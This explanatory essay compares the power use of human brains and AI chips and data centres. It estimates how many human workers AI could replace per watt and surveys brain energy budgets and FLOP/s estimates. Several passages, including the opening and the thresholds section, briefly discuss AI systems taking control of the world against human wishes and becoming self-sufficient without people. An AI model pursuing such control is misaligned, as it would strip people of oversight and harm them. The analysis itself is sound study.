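# The energy and computing efficiency of human brains and AI systems, and what it means for replacing human labour

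## The question and the units needed to answer it

People and AI systems can now do some of the same work, but they use very different amounts of power. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, puts the human brain's power use at 20 watts, less than most laptop chargers supply. One H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts according to its maker, NVIDIA. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of each site. It lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest in operation in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. One chip can therefore use as much power as 35 brains, and this data centre as much as about 50 million.

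Can AI replace human workers before it becomes far more efficient? If AI had to match the brain's efficiency first, replacing human labour would have to wait for better machines. A takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world against human wishes, might have to wait too. Energy efficiency means useful work done per joule of energy. "Work" can be anything from one arithmetic operation to a finished tax return, so anyone comparing brains with AI systems has to specify which kind of work they mean.

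Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would need too much energy to run on present kinds of chip. Their equation multiplies the power one brain uses by the factor by which computers are less efficient than brains, the number of brains the AI has to outdo, and the margin of its superiority. The result depends almost entirely on the efficiency factor, which they took from the electricity a supercomputer needs to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail. They defend this choice by arguing that any machine as intelligent as a person must do a comparable amount of computation, whatever its design. But an AI system that drafts a contract does not simulate neurons in that detail, and the power needed for such a simulation may have little to do with the power needed to draft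 the contract. The alternative is to start from AI systems that do useful work and measure the power they use for each unit of it.

### Power, energy and computation

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. The unit of energy is the joule, and one watt is one joule per second. Electricity bills use a larger unit, the kilowatt-hour: the energy that a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. Over a full day a brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour, an H100 at full power about 17, and a one-gigawatt data centre 24 million. The brain gets its energy from food and the chip from the grid, but a joule is the same in both. (The rest of the body needs energy too, and a brain cannot work without it.)

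The unit of computing speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine does per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. NVIDIA's H100 chip can do about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA advertises twice that rate, but the chip reaches it only when half of a model's numbers are zeros that it can skip. How much useful work a machine does at a given speed depends on what it is calculating.

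AI systems use computation in two stages, training and inference. In training, a company adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model performs well. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that recent training runs of leading language models used around 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need more than 3,000 years for that, so companies use hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Inference is running the trained model to do work. A company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips can hold, whereas every human accountant has to learn accounting separately. The power used for each unit of AI work therefore goes mostly to inference, with the power used for training spread over all the copies.

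Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Many models also write reasoning tokens, which the user never sees, before they answer, so a one-line reply can take thousands of tokens. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Agents use even more tokens, partly because they have to read whatever each tool returns.

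### How many agents share one set of chips

AI companies almost never run a chip for a single agent, because of how the chip produces a token. This makes one chip, or one data centre, a poor unit to compare with one brain.

A model with 20 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, fills 40 of the 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory on an H100, the fast memory attached to the chip. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the chip has to read all 40 gigabytes to produce one token. The memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes about 12 milliseconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes about 0.04 milliseconds at full speed. With a single agent, the part of the chip that calculates would be idle more than 99% of the time.

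The remedy is to serve many agents together in a batch. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every agent's text, so one pass through the model produces the next token for each agent. On the figures above, nearly 300 agents could share a pass before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. The practical number is often lower because each agent's working context, the model's stored record of the text so far, also takes up memory, and the chip has to read it separately for each agent. The software that runs the model can let requests join and leave the batch between passes, so when one agent stops to wait for a tool, another can take its place.

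Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, describe the energy of such a pass as a sum of two parts. One is a fixed amount, mostly for reading the weights, which is the same however many requests are in the batch. The other is a smaller amount that each request adds for itself. If *a* is the shared energy, *e* the energy that each agent adds and *m* the number of agents, and if all the agents are alike, then

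energy per agent per pass = *a* / *m* + *e*

The shared energy *a* is divided among the agents in the batch, so with a hundred agents, each one's share is a hundredth of what it would be for one agent alone. The energy per agent can never fall below *e*, which limits what sharing can save. Agents with very long contexts reach that limit sooner because their own part is larger. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) makes the same point in terms of power: as a chip serves more requests at once, its power typically rises much less than its output, until the memory for contexts runs out.

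A model too large for one chip is spread over several, which together serve many agents. Epoch AI notes that a single data centre can also run many separate workloads for different users at the same time, so neither a chip nor a data centre corresponds to one worker. A gigawatt site uses as much power as 50 million brains, but its efficiency also depends on how much work it does. It would be as efficient as human brains if it did the work of 50 million people, and a tenth as efficient if it did the work of five million.

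### Workers from watts

The number of workers that AI could stand in for follows from a division:

**N = P / w**

*P* is the power available for running AI, in watts. *N* is the number of human-equivalent workers, or digital workers. One digital worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much as one person does in a working day, on tasks that AI can do. It need not be one agent: an agent that works fast and through the night may count as several digital workers, and a slow or unreliable one as a fraction. The last quantity, *w*, is the power behind each digital worker, averaged over all 24 hours because data centres do not go home in the evening:

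*w* = (energy for one person's working day of output) / (24 hours)

*P* and *w* have to cover the same equipment. Ostrovsky reports that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the AI chips, and that cooling takes a significant share of the rest. If *P* is the power of the whole site, a *w* that counts only the chips would be less than half of its true value. The gigawatt at New Carlisle covers all the computing hardware but not the cooling. For companies such as Amazon, Epoch AI by default multiplies such a figure by about 1.2 to get the peak power of the whole facility. The gigawatt figure is also a capacity, so the average draw may be lower. *P* includes only power that has chips to use it, so a new power station adds nothing to *N* until someone installs the hardware.

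An invented example shows how *w* can change. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company settles 20 claims a day. An AI agent settles the same claims equally well, using 120,000 tokens per claim, and each token takes a thousandth of a watt-hour (3.6 joules), including cooling and all other overhead. Each claim then takes 120 watt-hours, and a day's claims take 2.4 kilowatt-hours. That averages 100 watts over 24 hours, so a gigawatt would power enough AI agents to do the work of ten million such clerks.

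First, researchers find a smaller model that settles claims just as well with half the computation per token. The company then buys chips that do twice as many operations per joule. Finally, because the agent is now so cheap to run, the managers tell it to read each customer's full history and check its own reasoning several times, which takes ten times as many tokens.

| Invented case | Tokens per claim | Watt-hours per token | *w* | *N* from one gigawatt |
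|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120,000 | 0.001 | 100 W | 10 million |
| With the smaller model | 120,000 | 0.0005 | 50 W | 20 million |
| With the new chips too | 120,000 | 0.00025 | 25 W | 40 million |
| With the longer checks too | 1,200,000 | 0.00025 | 250 W | 4 million |

Energy per token fell to a quarter, but each digital clerk now uses two and a half times as much power as at the start. If the longer checks catch errors that a human clerk would miss, the digital clerk arguably does more than one human clerk's work, which would lower *w* again. We can't resolve this by measuring the chips, because it depends on what the insurer counts as a settled claim.

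Even for a given model, the energy per token varies. Yang and Armour stress that it also depends on the hardware, the batching software and the length of the texts. So each value of *w* applies only to a particular job, done in a particular way at a particular date, and what AI agents draw in practice has to be measured.

### Four thresholds

To say that AI "replaces" human labour can mean at least four things, and each sets its own limit on *w*.

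The least demanding threshold is that AI can do a job at all. Efficiency hardly matters here, because a system that drew a megawatt to do one person's work would still pass. Energy prevents this only if the system needs more power than anyone can provide, as Stiefel and Coggan claim superintelligence would. Doing a job at all is also far from doing it well. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, uses the word "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a whole sector producing with no people in it. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and harvesters raise yields greatly but still need people. Cotra distinguishes adequacy from "supremacy", the much later point at which a sector would produce more if the people left.

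A second threshold is that AI does the job for less money than a person. The limit on *w* then depends on wages and the prices of electricity and chips, not on the brain's 20 watts. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 250-watt claims clerk would use 60 cents of electricity a day. The chips, the building and any people who check the results also cost money.

AI could be cheap and still be too scarce to replace most workers. The number it could replace follows directly from *N* = *P* / *w*. To replace 100 million workers with 10 gigawatts, AI would have to use no more than 100 watts per worker. With 100 gigawatts, it could use up to 1,000 watts per worker. More power stations and chips can therefore make up for lower efficiency, but they cost money and take time to build. For physical jobs, *w* must also include the robot's power use.

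The remaining threshold is self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to keep their own power, chips and machines going without human workers. Cotra's test, also in Planned Obsolescence, is whether the AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain power lines, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings, all of which takes energy beyond what the computers use. Their power stations would have to produce more energy than the whole system consumes. But they would need to replace only the workers who keep these industries running, not hairdressers or schoolteachers. Cotra points out that the robots would already have to be in place. If people still did the repairs at power plants when they died, even very capable AI systems might struggle to build robots to replace them before the electricity failed.

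AI need not cross these thresholds in a fixed order. A government at war might pay for AI that costs more than soldiers or analysts, and AI could become self-sufficient while most people still had jobs. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could gain lasting control of the world before becoming self-sufficient, while they still relied on people for essential physical work.

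## How much energy a person uses to think and work

Neuroscientists calculate the brain's power from the fuel it burns, which is almost entirely glucose, a sugar carried in the blood. A young adult's brain uses about 77 milligrams of glucose a minute, a figure that *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) takes from earlier measurements. Burning a milligram of glucose releases about 15.6 joules, so the brain uses about 20 watts. Other estimates are similar. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives 17 watts, and a review titled *The blood-brain barrier* gives 15 to 20.

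About 40% of the energy in glucose goes into ATP, the molecule that powers most of what a cell does, and the rest turns into heat, according to *Brain Temperature*, another review. So the brain's cells can use roughly 8 of its 20 watts.

### Where the 20 watts go

A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane by pumping sodium ions out. To send a signal, it lets some of them back in. This produces a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, which travels down the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the neuron usually releases glutamate, a chemical that opens channels in the next cell and lets sodium flow in. Pumps then push the ions back out of both cells, using the energy of one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions. Researchers can therefore estimate the energy a signal uses from the number of sodium ions pumped out.

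Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated the energy used by rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the bodies of neurons and most synapses. They calculated that one spike lets in more than a billion sodium ions, and that pumping them back out takes about 380 million ATP molecules. The spike also triggers about 2,000 releases of glutamate, which together take another 330 million. They assumed that each neuron fires four times a second, added the energy for maintaining the resting voltage, and multiplied by the number of neurons in a gram of tissue. This gave 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Upkeep unrelated to signals added another 10, bringing the total to 40, within the range of 33 to 50 measured in rats.

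However, they wrongly assumed that a spike lets in four times as many sodium ions as it strictly needs, a figure from the giant axon of the squid. Later experiments on mammals found a factor of only 1.24 in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) corrected for this in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, which cut the spikes' share of signalling energy from 47% to 21% and raised the share for currents on the receiving side of synapses from 34% to 50%. The corrected total, 27 micromoles, is below the measured range. Howarth and colleagues think the most likely reason is that nobody knows exactly how much energy upkeep takes.

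Lennie worked in the other direction, starting with the glucose that the human cortex burns and subtracting the share that does not depend on spikes. Drugs that block the ion pumps cut the brain's energy use by about half, so he attributed the other half to upkeep. Maintaining resting voltages took another 38% of the total, which left 13% for spikes and their effects. Human neurons are larger than rat neurons and have more synapses, so he estimated that each spike uses 3.3 times as much energy. The 13% would be enough for only about one spike per neuron every six seconds. If neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

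The table converts the three budgets to shares of all the energy that the tissue uses.

| Share of total energy | Attwell and Laughlin, rodents | Howarth and colleagues, rodents | Lennie, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep unrelated to signals | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Resting voltages | 10% | 15% | 38% |
| Spikes | 35% | 16% | 5% |
| Synapses | 30% | 44% | 8% |

Lennie's low estimate of the share of energy used for signalling remains unsettled. He scaled up 2001 estimates of the energy used per spike, and correcting them would slightly raise the firing rate he calculated, to about one spike every four or five seconds. Newer energy budgets differ from his by much more than this correction. In the budget that Jamadar and colleagues report, signalling uses 70% of the grey matter's energy, mostly at synapses, and upkeep uses only 11%. In white matter, the long-distance wiring between regions, signalling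 uses just 18%. The brain's total power has been measured, but its division among these uses is estimated from models and is much less certain.

Upkeep in brain cells consists largely of rebuilding their own parts. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one process after another in slices of young rats' brains and measured how much less oxygen the tissue used. Replacing the two main kinds of fibre in the cells' internal skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of the oxygen, making fats for 18%, and making proteins for little. Engl and Attwell (2015), in *Non-signalling energy use in the brain*, estimated that everything other than signalling accounts for just under half of the whole brain's energy use.

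Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the energy used for signalling into computation and communication. They counted as computation only a neuron's combining of its inputs and turning of the result into the timing of its next spike, and estimated the energy this takes by adding up the ATP needed to reverse the input currents. They counted spikes, the resting voltage of axons and the recycling of glutamate as communication, because these carry a result to other cells without changing it. They estimated that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. These are watts of ATP, so the 0.1 watts corresponds to about a quarter of a watt of glucose, little more than 1% of the brain's power.

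This split is uncertain. A year earlier, Levy and Calvert's preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, put computation at twice as much power and the ratio at about 20. The split is also hard to reconcile with the budget of Howarth and colleagues, in which the receiving side of synapses takes half of all signalling energy, because a neuron computes by adding up the currents there. Whatever the split, the figure to compare with an AI system is the brain's full 20 watts, rather than the 0.1 watts for computation alone. A neuron that could not maintain its voltage or send its result anywhere would do no useful work, and *w*, the power behind each digital worker, also covers moving data and cooling.

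### Why hard thinking takes little more energy than rest

Goal-directed mental work raises the brain's glucose use by only about 5% over rest, according to the review by Jamadar and colleagues, which takes the number from earlier research. Marcus Raichle's *The restless brain* (2015) puts the increase at "often less than 5%" and credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with noticing, more than 50 years earlier, that tasks hardly affect the brain's total energy use.

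Brain scans show large changes in energy use in particular places, but the brain's total use changes much less. Lennie cites measurements in which glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when someone goes from darkness to a flickering pattern. But the visual cortex is a small part of the brain, and activity elsewhere falls. During a demanding task, the regions that are busiest when the mind wanders become less active, and afterwards the pattern reverses.

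A 5 percent increase on the brain's 20 watts is one watt, so eight hours of concentration take about 8 extra watt-hours, or 7 kilocalories, the energy in less than two grams of sugar. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* points out that 20 days of constant effort would use one extra day's worth of brain energy, which could have mattered to ancestors who were short of food. Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist interviewed for the article, thinks that mental tiredness evolved to limit this extra energy use. If so, people can feel exhausted after a day of spreadsheets even though their brains have used little extra energy.

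The energy budgets explain most of this. Cells have to rebuild themselves and maintain their voltages whether or not a person is doing mental work. Neurons also keep firing when the person is at rest, as the brain stores memories, regulates the body and prepares for what may come next. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that some of this background activity keeps the brain ready, and that with much less of it the brain would save energy but be slow to start a task.

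The energy a brain uses on a task therefore depends mostly on how long the task takes. If a tax return takes an hour, the brain uses about 21 watt-hours, 20 of which it would have used anyway. People also can't switch their brains off overnight or lend spare capacity to another worker, as the operators of AI chips can with their hardware.

### From the brain to the whole person

A brain needs a body, and the whole person uses an average of 116 watts on a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day, according to Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain*. The usual round figure for an adult is 100 watts. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy but makes up only 2% of its weight. People who do heavy physical work use more energy.

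The energy in food comes from sunlight, but the farms, fertiliser plants, lorries, shops and kitchens that supply it also use fuel and electricity. A common rule of thumb for the United States is that they use ten joules for each joule people eat. At that ratio, feeding a 100-watt body takes another 1,000 watts. The ratio depends heavily on diet and farming methods, and may be close to zero for a subsistence farmer with hand tools.

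The widest boundary includes all the energy a country uses, including in homes, cars, hospitals, factories and offices. This is around 9,000 watts per person in the United States, about half that in Germany or Japan, and roughly 2,400 watts on average worldwide.

The next table gives the energy used for one eight-hour working day within each boundary. The first column of kilowatt-hours covers only the hours at work. The second adds the other 16 hours, because workers need to eat and sleep to keep working. The last also adds weekends and holidays, by dividing a year's energy by 230 working days.

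| What is included | Watts | 8 hours at work (kWh) | Full 24 hours (kWh) | With days off (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Body | 100 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Body and food supply, US | 1,100 | 8.8 | 26 | 42 |
| All energy use per head, US | 9,000 | 72 | 216 | 343 |

Estimates of the energy used in a working day thus range from 0.16 to 343 kilowatt-hours, a factor of more than 2,000, although the person does the same work in every case. AI can therefore look wasteful or efficient, depending on whether it is compared with the figure at the top left of the table or the one at the bottom right.

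*w* is an average over 24 hours, so it compares most directly with the full-day column. An AI system would match the brain at a *w* of 20 watts and the body at 100 watts. If AI also works through weekends and holidays, the figure for matching the brain rises to about 32 watts, because people use energy on all 365 days of the year to do 230 days of work.

### Upbringing, and all brains together

People use energy for years before they start work. Twenty years at 100 watts is about 17.5 megawatt-hours. This estimate is somewhat too high, because small children use much less than 100 watts. The brain's share of a child's energy use can reach about half. An H100 chip at full power would take nearly three years to use 17.5 megawatt-hours, and the New Carlisle data centre at full capacity would take one minute.

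Upbringing is the nearest human counterpart to training a model. Spread over a 40-year career, it adds about 1.9 kilowatt-hours to the body's 3.8 for each working day. Twenty years of retirement would add the same amount. At the American rate of 9,000 watts per person, the first 20 years of life take nearly 1,600 megawatt-hours.

The brains of all eight billion people together run on about 160 gigawatts, as much as some 150 data centres the size of the one in New Carlisle. Around 3.5 billion people have jobs, and their brains use about 70 gigawatts of this. All human bodies together use about 800 gigawatts. People also use about 19,000 gigawatts from fuel and electricity generation, and all human brains together run on less than 1% of that amount.

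AI would need 160 gigawatts to do everyone's thinking only if it used 20 watts per person.

### Whether to count a worker's whole life

People use energy whether or not they work, so it may seem unfair to count all of it as energy used for work. Suppose an AI agent replaces an accountant in Ohio. The accountant still eats, sleeps and heats the house. Even if the agent draws far less than 9,000 watts, the country's energy use probably rises, because the agent's use is added to the accountant's.

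The country saves only the energy that the job itself required. Hard thinking accounts for just one watt of this. Commuting uses far more. Driving 15 kilometres each way, at seven litres of petrol per 100 kilometres, takes about 19 kilowatt-hours a day, eight times what the accountant's body uses. If the office closes, the energy for its heating and lighting is saved too. The objection is therefore right that, when working out whether replacing a worker saves energy, one should count only the energy use that would stop if the job did.

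Mental work uses only one extra watt, but an employer has to hire the whole person. If only the extra energy counted, a day's mental work would take 0.008 kilowatt-hours, and even a very good machine would seem to use far more. But the machine would have to be counted the same way, and one more agent in a batch adds only its own small part, *e*. A comparison can use extra energy for both or full upkeep for both. The choice of what to count would determine the result if we compared the accountant's extra watt with the agent's full share of a data centre, or the agent's extra energy with the energy used over the accountant's whole life.

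Much of the 9,000 watts goes into things that people work in order to have, such as warm houses and holidays, which are not inputs to a job like accounting. An accountant in India may do the same work in a country that uses about a tenth as much energy per person, but this does not make the Indian accountant ten times as energy-efficient at accounting. The figure also divides the country's energy among everyone, including children and pensioners. Dividing it among only people with jobs would roughly double the figure.

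A comparison of how efficiently brains and machines turn energy into thought should set the brain's 20 watts against the power used by a chip and its share of memory, networking and cooling. The body's 100 watts are a better match for a machine that also has to move around.

None of these boundaries predicts what an employer will choose, because the employer pays a wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2.4 kilowatt-hours that a body uses in a day would cost 24 cents as electricity, far less than a day's wage in a rich country.

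In a world without people, the objection no longer applies, because there would be no human lives to go on regardless. The AI systems would have to be self-sufficient, so it would be fair to compare them with a whole society that feeds its workers and raises their successors, using the world average of 2,400 watts per person or whatever a more frugal society could manage. *P*, the power available for running AI, could also include much of the 19,000 gigawatts that humanity now uses, provided that the machines could keep the power stations, wells and mines running.

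## How much computation would match a brain

No machine can yet do everything a brain does, so nobody can measure how much power such a machine would use. Researchers have instead estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain. Multiplying that number by the energy a chip uses per operation gives the machine's power.

The most detailed estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week.

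An amount of computation that is enough to match a brain may be far more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without knowing whether half as many would do. Similarly, an AI system that works differently from a brain might need far fewer FLOP/s than any estimate based on the brain.

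### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts the signals neurons send each other. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. He thinks neurons fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. Lennie's energy budget for the cortex allows each neuron one spike every four to six seconds, which is within this range. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

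In a simple model, each arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real process is more complicated. A program also has to work out when each neuron fires, for which he allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Values from the middle of these ranges give

3 × 10^14 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP ≈ 10^15 FLOP/s

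10^11 neurons × 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron = 10^15 FLOP/s

or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in total. With the lowest and highest values, the estimate runs from about 10^13 to 10^17.

The brain also learns, mostly by changing its synapses, and its cells signal in other ways, such as through chemicals that spread between them. Carlsmith thinks the same range covers learning, partly because many of the synaptic changes are slow, and he doubts that the other signals add much. Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate he cites, each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. This suggests that glial cells don't do most of the brain's information processing.

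The main uncertainty is how much detail a model of a neuron needs. Some experts start from simple models unless there is evidence that they leave out something important, while others want evidence that any simplification of the cell is safe. Experiments can't yet settle this, because nobody can record all of a neuron's inputs in a living brain. As of 2020, no simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans* behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, even though the worm has only 302 neurons and biologists have had a map of their wiring since 1986.

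Scaling up one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron to the whole brain would give about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and many do similar things, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower number more convincing.

### Comparing parts of the brain with computer programs

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations per second if its job is to detect edges and motion. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed.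 Neural networks that predict its output more accurately use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling up by the same factors gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. He guessed that recognising images as well as a human does would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. That makes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With more extreme guesses, the range widens to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. In his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith calls the two guesses "very made-up".

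Physics gives a rough upper bound on the computation needed to match a brain. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at a given temperature. It implies that an ideal computer doing ordinary arithmetic on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than this. The bound isn't strict, because a brain doesn't have to work by ordinary arithmetic, and a computer can in theory do long calculations while erasing very few bits.

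### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

Large computers often spend more time moving data than calculating, and the brain uses much of its energy to send signals. The research group AI Impacts therefore compared brains and computers by how fast they move information, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). As the group's *Brain performance in TEPS* explains, a computer taking the test searches a large random network of points joined by edges, starting from one point and moving out to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second.

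In the brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one edge. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015), Katja Grace multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best supercomputer at the time, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range. In November 2025 a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips reached 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, according to NVIDIA.

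At full power those chips would draw 5.7 megawatts, as much as nearly 290,000 brains. Computers are much more efficient on small networks that fit inside one machine. The leader of Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranking for small data followed 22 billion edges per second per watt. At that rate, matching the brain would take between 800 watts and 29 kilowatts. However, the network in that test had only about 67 million points, compared with the brain's 10^11 neurons, so signals didn't have to travel far.

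These results show that computers are very inefficient at following connections through a vast, irregular network. Language models involve little of this work because they mostly multiply large, regular tables of numbers, which a chip can read from memory in order. The TEPS comparison is therefore a better guide to how hard it is to copy the brain's wiring than to how much power a language model needs to draft a contract.

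AI Impacts also converted its estimate into FLOP/s. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, which would put the brain at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio varies by machine, and the H100 cluster has about 20,000 FLOP/s for each TEPS, partly because AI chips do less precise arithmetic. That ratio would put the brain at up to 10^19 FLOP/s. In a looser comparison, the AI researcher Paul Christiano judged the brain's communication capacity to be no better than that of a V100, an older NVIDIA chip, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

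### From FLOP/s to watts

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

One H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 700 watts, so on Carlsmith's central estimate a machine that matched a brain would use about 35 times as much power as the brain does. The machine could also work three eight-hour days every 24 hours. The power needed per digital worker, *w*, would then be about 235 watts, plus power for cooling and other equipment.

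The table converts each estimate to power in the same way.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | Power on H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 | 7 W to 70 kW |
| Retina, simple model | 10^12 to 10^15 | 0.7 W to 700 W |
| Retina, neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | 7 kW to 70 MW |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 7 W to 210 kW |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 7 kW to 210 kW |
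| Landauer limit | at most 7 × 10^21 | at most 5 GW |

Even the range Carlsmith trusts most runs from a third to 3,500 times the power a brain uses. These estimates can't show whether AI is more or less efficient than a brain, but they make it unlikely that matching one brain would take a whole power station.

### Why memory may matter more

All the figures in the table assume that the chips are never short of data. Carlsmith makes this assumption to keep the question manageable, and warns that memory is often the bottleneck. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich found this when he simulated a brain-sized network. Storing its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program had to recompute the connections at every time step.

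A brain-like program that stored just one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the program would need 1,250 chips to store it, even though one chip can do arithmetic fast enough to run it. At full power, the 1,250 chips would draw 875 kilowatts, as much as about 44,000 brains.

Identical copies of the program could, in principle, bring this down by sharing one set of stored synapses, just as agents in a batch share one set of weights. With 1,250 copies, each copy's share would again be about one chip and 700 watts. But people learn by changing their own synapses. If each copy had to do the same, it would need its own 100 terabytes, and most of the saving would be lost. The energy efficiency of a brain-like AI may therefore depend heavily on whether its copies can learn separately without each storing a full set of synapses.

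### Could a gaming computer be enough?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks that far less arithmetic and memory could be enough. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a graphics card that does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. His estimate is for about three years after people widely know how to build such an AI, when they have had time to make it efficient. The card draws up to about 450 watts, or 22 times as much power as a brain.

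Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's count of signals but prefers the lower values, 10^13 to 10^14 spikes crossing synapses per second, at one FLOP each. He then argues that even this is too high, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns would not need to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but would need thousands of times as much computation to get the same answer by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator.

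He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce its behaviour perfectly needed a 3,000-megahertz PC, but in the 1990s less accurate programs ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs.

Byrnes argues that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, even though it has 100 trillion synapses. Someone would accumulate that much by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seems to him too high if anything. The RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes from its memory 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A hundred gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes had already allowed for errors of this size, so he did not change his probabilities.

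Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware, objected in the comments that the amount of information stored is the wrong measure. Compact storage usually takes more work to use, and Cannell thinks the brain uses many synapses to save energy. Graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense tables of numbers, whereas most possible connections in the brain don't exist. He estimates that running a brain-sized network on such cards would take 10^17 FLOP/s, and that it would take about 100 cards just to read the synapses fast enough. Byrnes replied that the language model GPT-3 seems to use fewer operations than the brain's language areas for a similar amount of thinking, which he wouldn't expect if the brain's many synapses were there to save computation.

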